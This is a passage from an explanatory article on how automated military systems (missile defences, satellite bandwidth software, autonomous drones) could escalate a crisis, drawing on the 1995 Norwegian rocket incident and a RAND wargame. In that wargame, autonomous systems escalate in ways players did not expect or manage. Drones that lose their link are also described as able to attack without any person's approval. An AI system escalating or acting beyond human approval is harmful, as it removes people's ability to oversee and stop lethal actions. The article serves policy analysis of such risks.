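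Fear of such an attack could lead a government to remove human decisions before any attack happened. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a government that expects to lose a conventional war very quickly might adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or delegate launch authority in advance. Fewer people could then stop an exchange in the networks from leading to a nuclear launch, even though the exchange would be no faster than before.

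### An interceptor that looks like an attack

A missile defence launches rockets too, and another state may not know what they are for. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice hadn't reached the crews. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

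| Link | Automatic, human or unknown |
|---|---|
| A missile defence launches an interceptor | Automatic or human, depending on its mode |
| Another state's sensors detect the launch | Automatic |
| Software or an operator classifies the rocket | Unknown mix |
| That state retaliates | Human, as far as is publicly known |

An interceptor could be harder to dismiss than the Norwegian rocket. The United States keeps interceptors in Alaska that could fly towards Russia on their way to meet a North Korean missile, and they would probably take off during a crisis. An automatic defence that responded to a large false alarm might also launch dozens of interceptors at once, many more than the five missiles that looked suspiciously few to Petrov.

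Missile defence interceptors can also threaten satellites. In 2008 a US Navy cruiser used a modified one to destroy a failed American satellite. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that weapons and sensors that can be used both for missile defence and against satellites blur the line between defence and preemption. It says automatic cueing makes this worse, because an opponent has to infer American intentions from a process that even Americans may struggle to reconstruct.

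This path is still the least likely of the four to run at machine speed. A rocket has to fly for several minutes before its path shows where it is going. A state that launches on warning has to act before its opponent's missiles land, but it doesn't have to act before the opponent's interceptors do. The risk is much greater if jamming or a cyber-attack has already disabled the sensors needed to correct the mistake.

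### Software that decides who stays connected

Armed forces use satellites to communicate, navigate and watch the enemy, and software increasingly decides which users get the available capacity. According to The Space Review, this software acts in milliseconds, following rules that people wrote months earlier. The rules cover whose traffic slows down first, where a service works, and who may receive an image. In a crisis, these seemingly ordinary engineering settings can determine which unit stays connected.

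| Link | Automatic, human or unknown |
|---|---|
| Interference blocks some satellite links | Often automatic |
| Software moves the traffic and drops what doesn't fit | Automatic |
| Drones that lose their connection follow their lost-link rules | Automatic |
| Commanders who lose their picture of the battle respond | Human |

Suppose a force sends eight gigabits a second over ten links that can each carry one. If a jammer blocks two links, the other eight can just carry everything. If it blocks a third, the software has to drop an eighth of the traffic. A priority list written in peacetime might put a border unit's drone video last, so the unit would lose that video when it needed it most. Its commander might reasonably suspect an attack on the unit, although the jammer was aimed at something else.

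This path can also combine with the first. The jamming, the reallocation and the drones' response to losing their link could all happen within seconds without anyone approving them. If any of those drones were authorized to attack new targets, they could kill people before anyone knew the software had moved the traffic.

The Space Review piece is an opinion article and gives no example of such an accident. Its main criticism is that logs record what the software did but rarely which alternatives it considered. It recommends that the Pentagon require records of the data, the options and their scores, and the model version used. These records would help investigators afterwards. The article also proposes naming an official who can override the software in an emergency, which would help during a crisis if the official noticed the problem in time.

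Moving a satellite is much slower than rerouting its traffic. If a satellite changes its speed along its orbit by Δv, its position shifts by about

3 × Δv × T

on each orbit, where *T* is the time one orbit takes. At an altitude of 550 km, *T* is about 96 minutes. A change of 0.1 m/s therefore moves the satellite about 1.7 km per orbit, and it needs roughly nine or ten hours to move 10 km. A satellite that starts to dodge a hostile neighbour within a second still gives people hours to see where it is going.

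Automatic collision avoidance is already routine in civilian spaceflight. SpaceX has reported to US regulators that its Starlink satellites made tens of thousands of avoidance manoeuvres in half a year. If two satellites both dodge, they could move into each other's way. NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that Starlink satellites would move and NASA's would stay on course, so that the satellites can't keep reacting to each other. Rival militaries would find it harder to agree on who gives way.

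Less is public about how satellites would defend themselves. A satellite might close a shutter in response to a laser or change frequency in response to jamming, and both responses could be automatic without harming anyone. No state is publicly known to let a satellite attack another satellite without a person's approval.

### RAND's game with thinking machines

RAND, a US research organisation, ran a wargame about a crisis that crossed several domains for its study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future in which China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power, according to the study's lead author, Yuna Wong, in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). All four countries have AI and autonomous systems. The players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used these settings to show resolve.

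The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, recounts the moves:

1. The United States used a cyber-attack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system. This had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous. China only watched.
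3. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was lost.
5. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
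7. China fired missiles at both fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people didn't expect and couldn't manage. The sequence of moves supports the point about speed less well. Missile defence, probably the fastest system involved, didn't provoke any escalation. The crisis grew because the Americans misunderstood the blockade and because destroying uncrewed vehicles seemed like a minor step. According to the Foundation, the United States and Japan decided to sink the submarine after concluding that China's behaviour was unacceptable.

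Wong said the first human deaths in the game "really raised the temperature", although her team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. China was closer to the riskier arrangement in the game. The drawback of the safer one was that it left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves.

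The outcome of a single wargame depends heavily on its players and cannot show how likely such a crisis is. It is better evidence that fighting can spread from networks to ships, aircraft and missiles while people are making many of the decisions.

### Whether human decisions would stop a cascade

Sceptics think a full cascade is unlikely because it would have to get past people with strong reasons to stop it. Horowitz adds in a 2026 article that nuclear war plans already allow for rapid defeat in a conventional war, so such a defeat might not cause the panic that others expect. Horowitz acknowledges that command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces complicate this argument.

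Moving to another domain can calm a conflict. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, the United States replaced a planned air strike with cyber-attacks. The Forge calls this horizontal escalation because it widened the conflict into a new domain, but the cyber-attacks were probably less deadly than the strike would have been.

How much protection several decision-makers provide depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a false alarm has to get past three people, each of whom would wrongly let it through one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will fail once in 1,000 alarms. But if all three rely on the same corrupted screen, each of the last two might repeat the first one's mistake eight times in ten. The chance that all three fail is then

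0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4%,

which is 64 times as high. These numbers are invented, but jamming and cyber-attacks are exactly the kind of events that could mislead everyone at once.

The main reply to the sceptics is that people have to respond to what fast systems have already done. An officer can refuse to launch a missile, but can't bring back a destroyed patrol or recover minutes of lost radar coverage. Horowitz notes that speed also pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgements. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first and sometimes too little later, so human checks may be weakest soon after a system enters service.

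These checks also depend more on practice than on law. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) calls it a myth that the US requires a human in the loop.

The Baltic incidents support both sides of this argument. Governments had time to be careful, and none attacked Russia. But Latvia's prime minister still lost office, and NATO pilots began shooting at drones that nobody had meant to send there. An unbroken cascade from jamming to war within minutes therefore looks unlikely at present. It seems much more plausible that machines would create a dangerous situation within seconds and people would make it worse over the following hours.

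### Pauses, hotlines and rules made in advance

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposed a treaty that would rely on an automatic pause in each state's own systems, because no one in a war controls both sides' weapons as a stock exchange controls its trading system. Surveillance would continue during a pause so that commanders could see what was happening. The Center cites the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for cooperation. But a software pause would be harder to verify than a chemical weapons ban, because inspectors can test a sample for nerve agent, while a state could remove the pause after they left.

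A pause order also has to reach the weapon, which may be impossible if jamming started the crisis. One solution is to make permission to attack expire. A drone might need a new signal every 30 seconds to keep attacking, so jamming would stop the attack. But an enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming it, so militaries that expect heavy jamming will be tempted to let their drones keep attacking without a signal.

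Hotlines are too slow to stop an exchange between machines, but they can help the people who decide what happens next. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be translated. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year. A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

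Rules that states agree on before a crisis don't require a call during it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Horowitz proposes a similar Autonomous Incidents Agreement, with a forum where states would share information about deploying systems that use machine learning. This could help states recognise when an incident is an accident, though they are unlikely to reveal the firing rules that matter most.

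A state can also adopt rules by itself. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, in which large American and Chinese fleets of uncrewed vehicles met during a South China Sea crisis. Existing rules suited these vehicles badly, because some require a ship to have lookouts on duty and others apply only to crewed craft. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused or broke them. Tom Shugart, the former submarine commander who convened the game, argued that the United States would lose little by doing so, because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway.

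How much one side's restraint helps depends on how strongly the other side responds. If China's systems responded to each American action with one 1.5 times as large, and American systems responded to each Chinese action with one 0.6 times as large, the gain over a full loop would be 0.9 and the exchange would die out. If China's responses were twice as large as the American actions, the gain would be 1.2, and American restraint would slow the escalation but not stop it.
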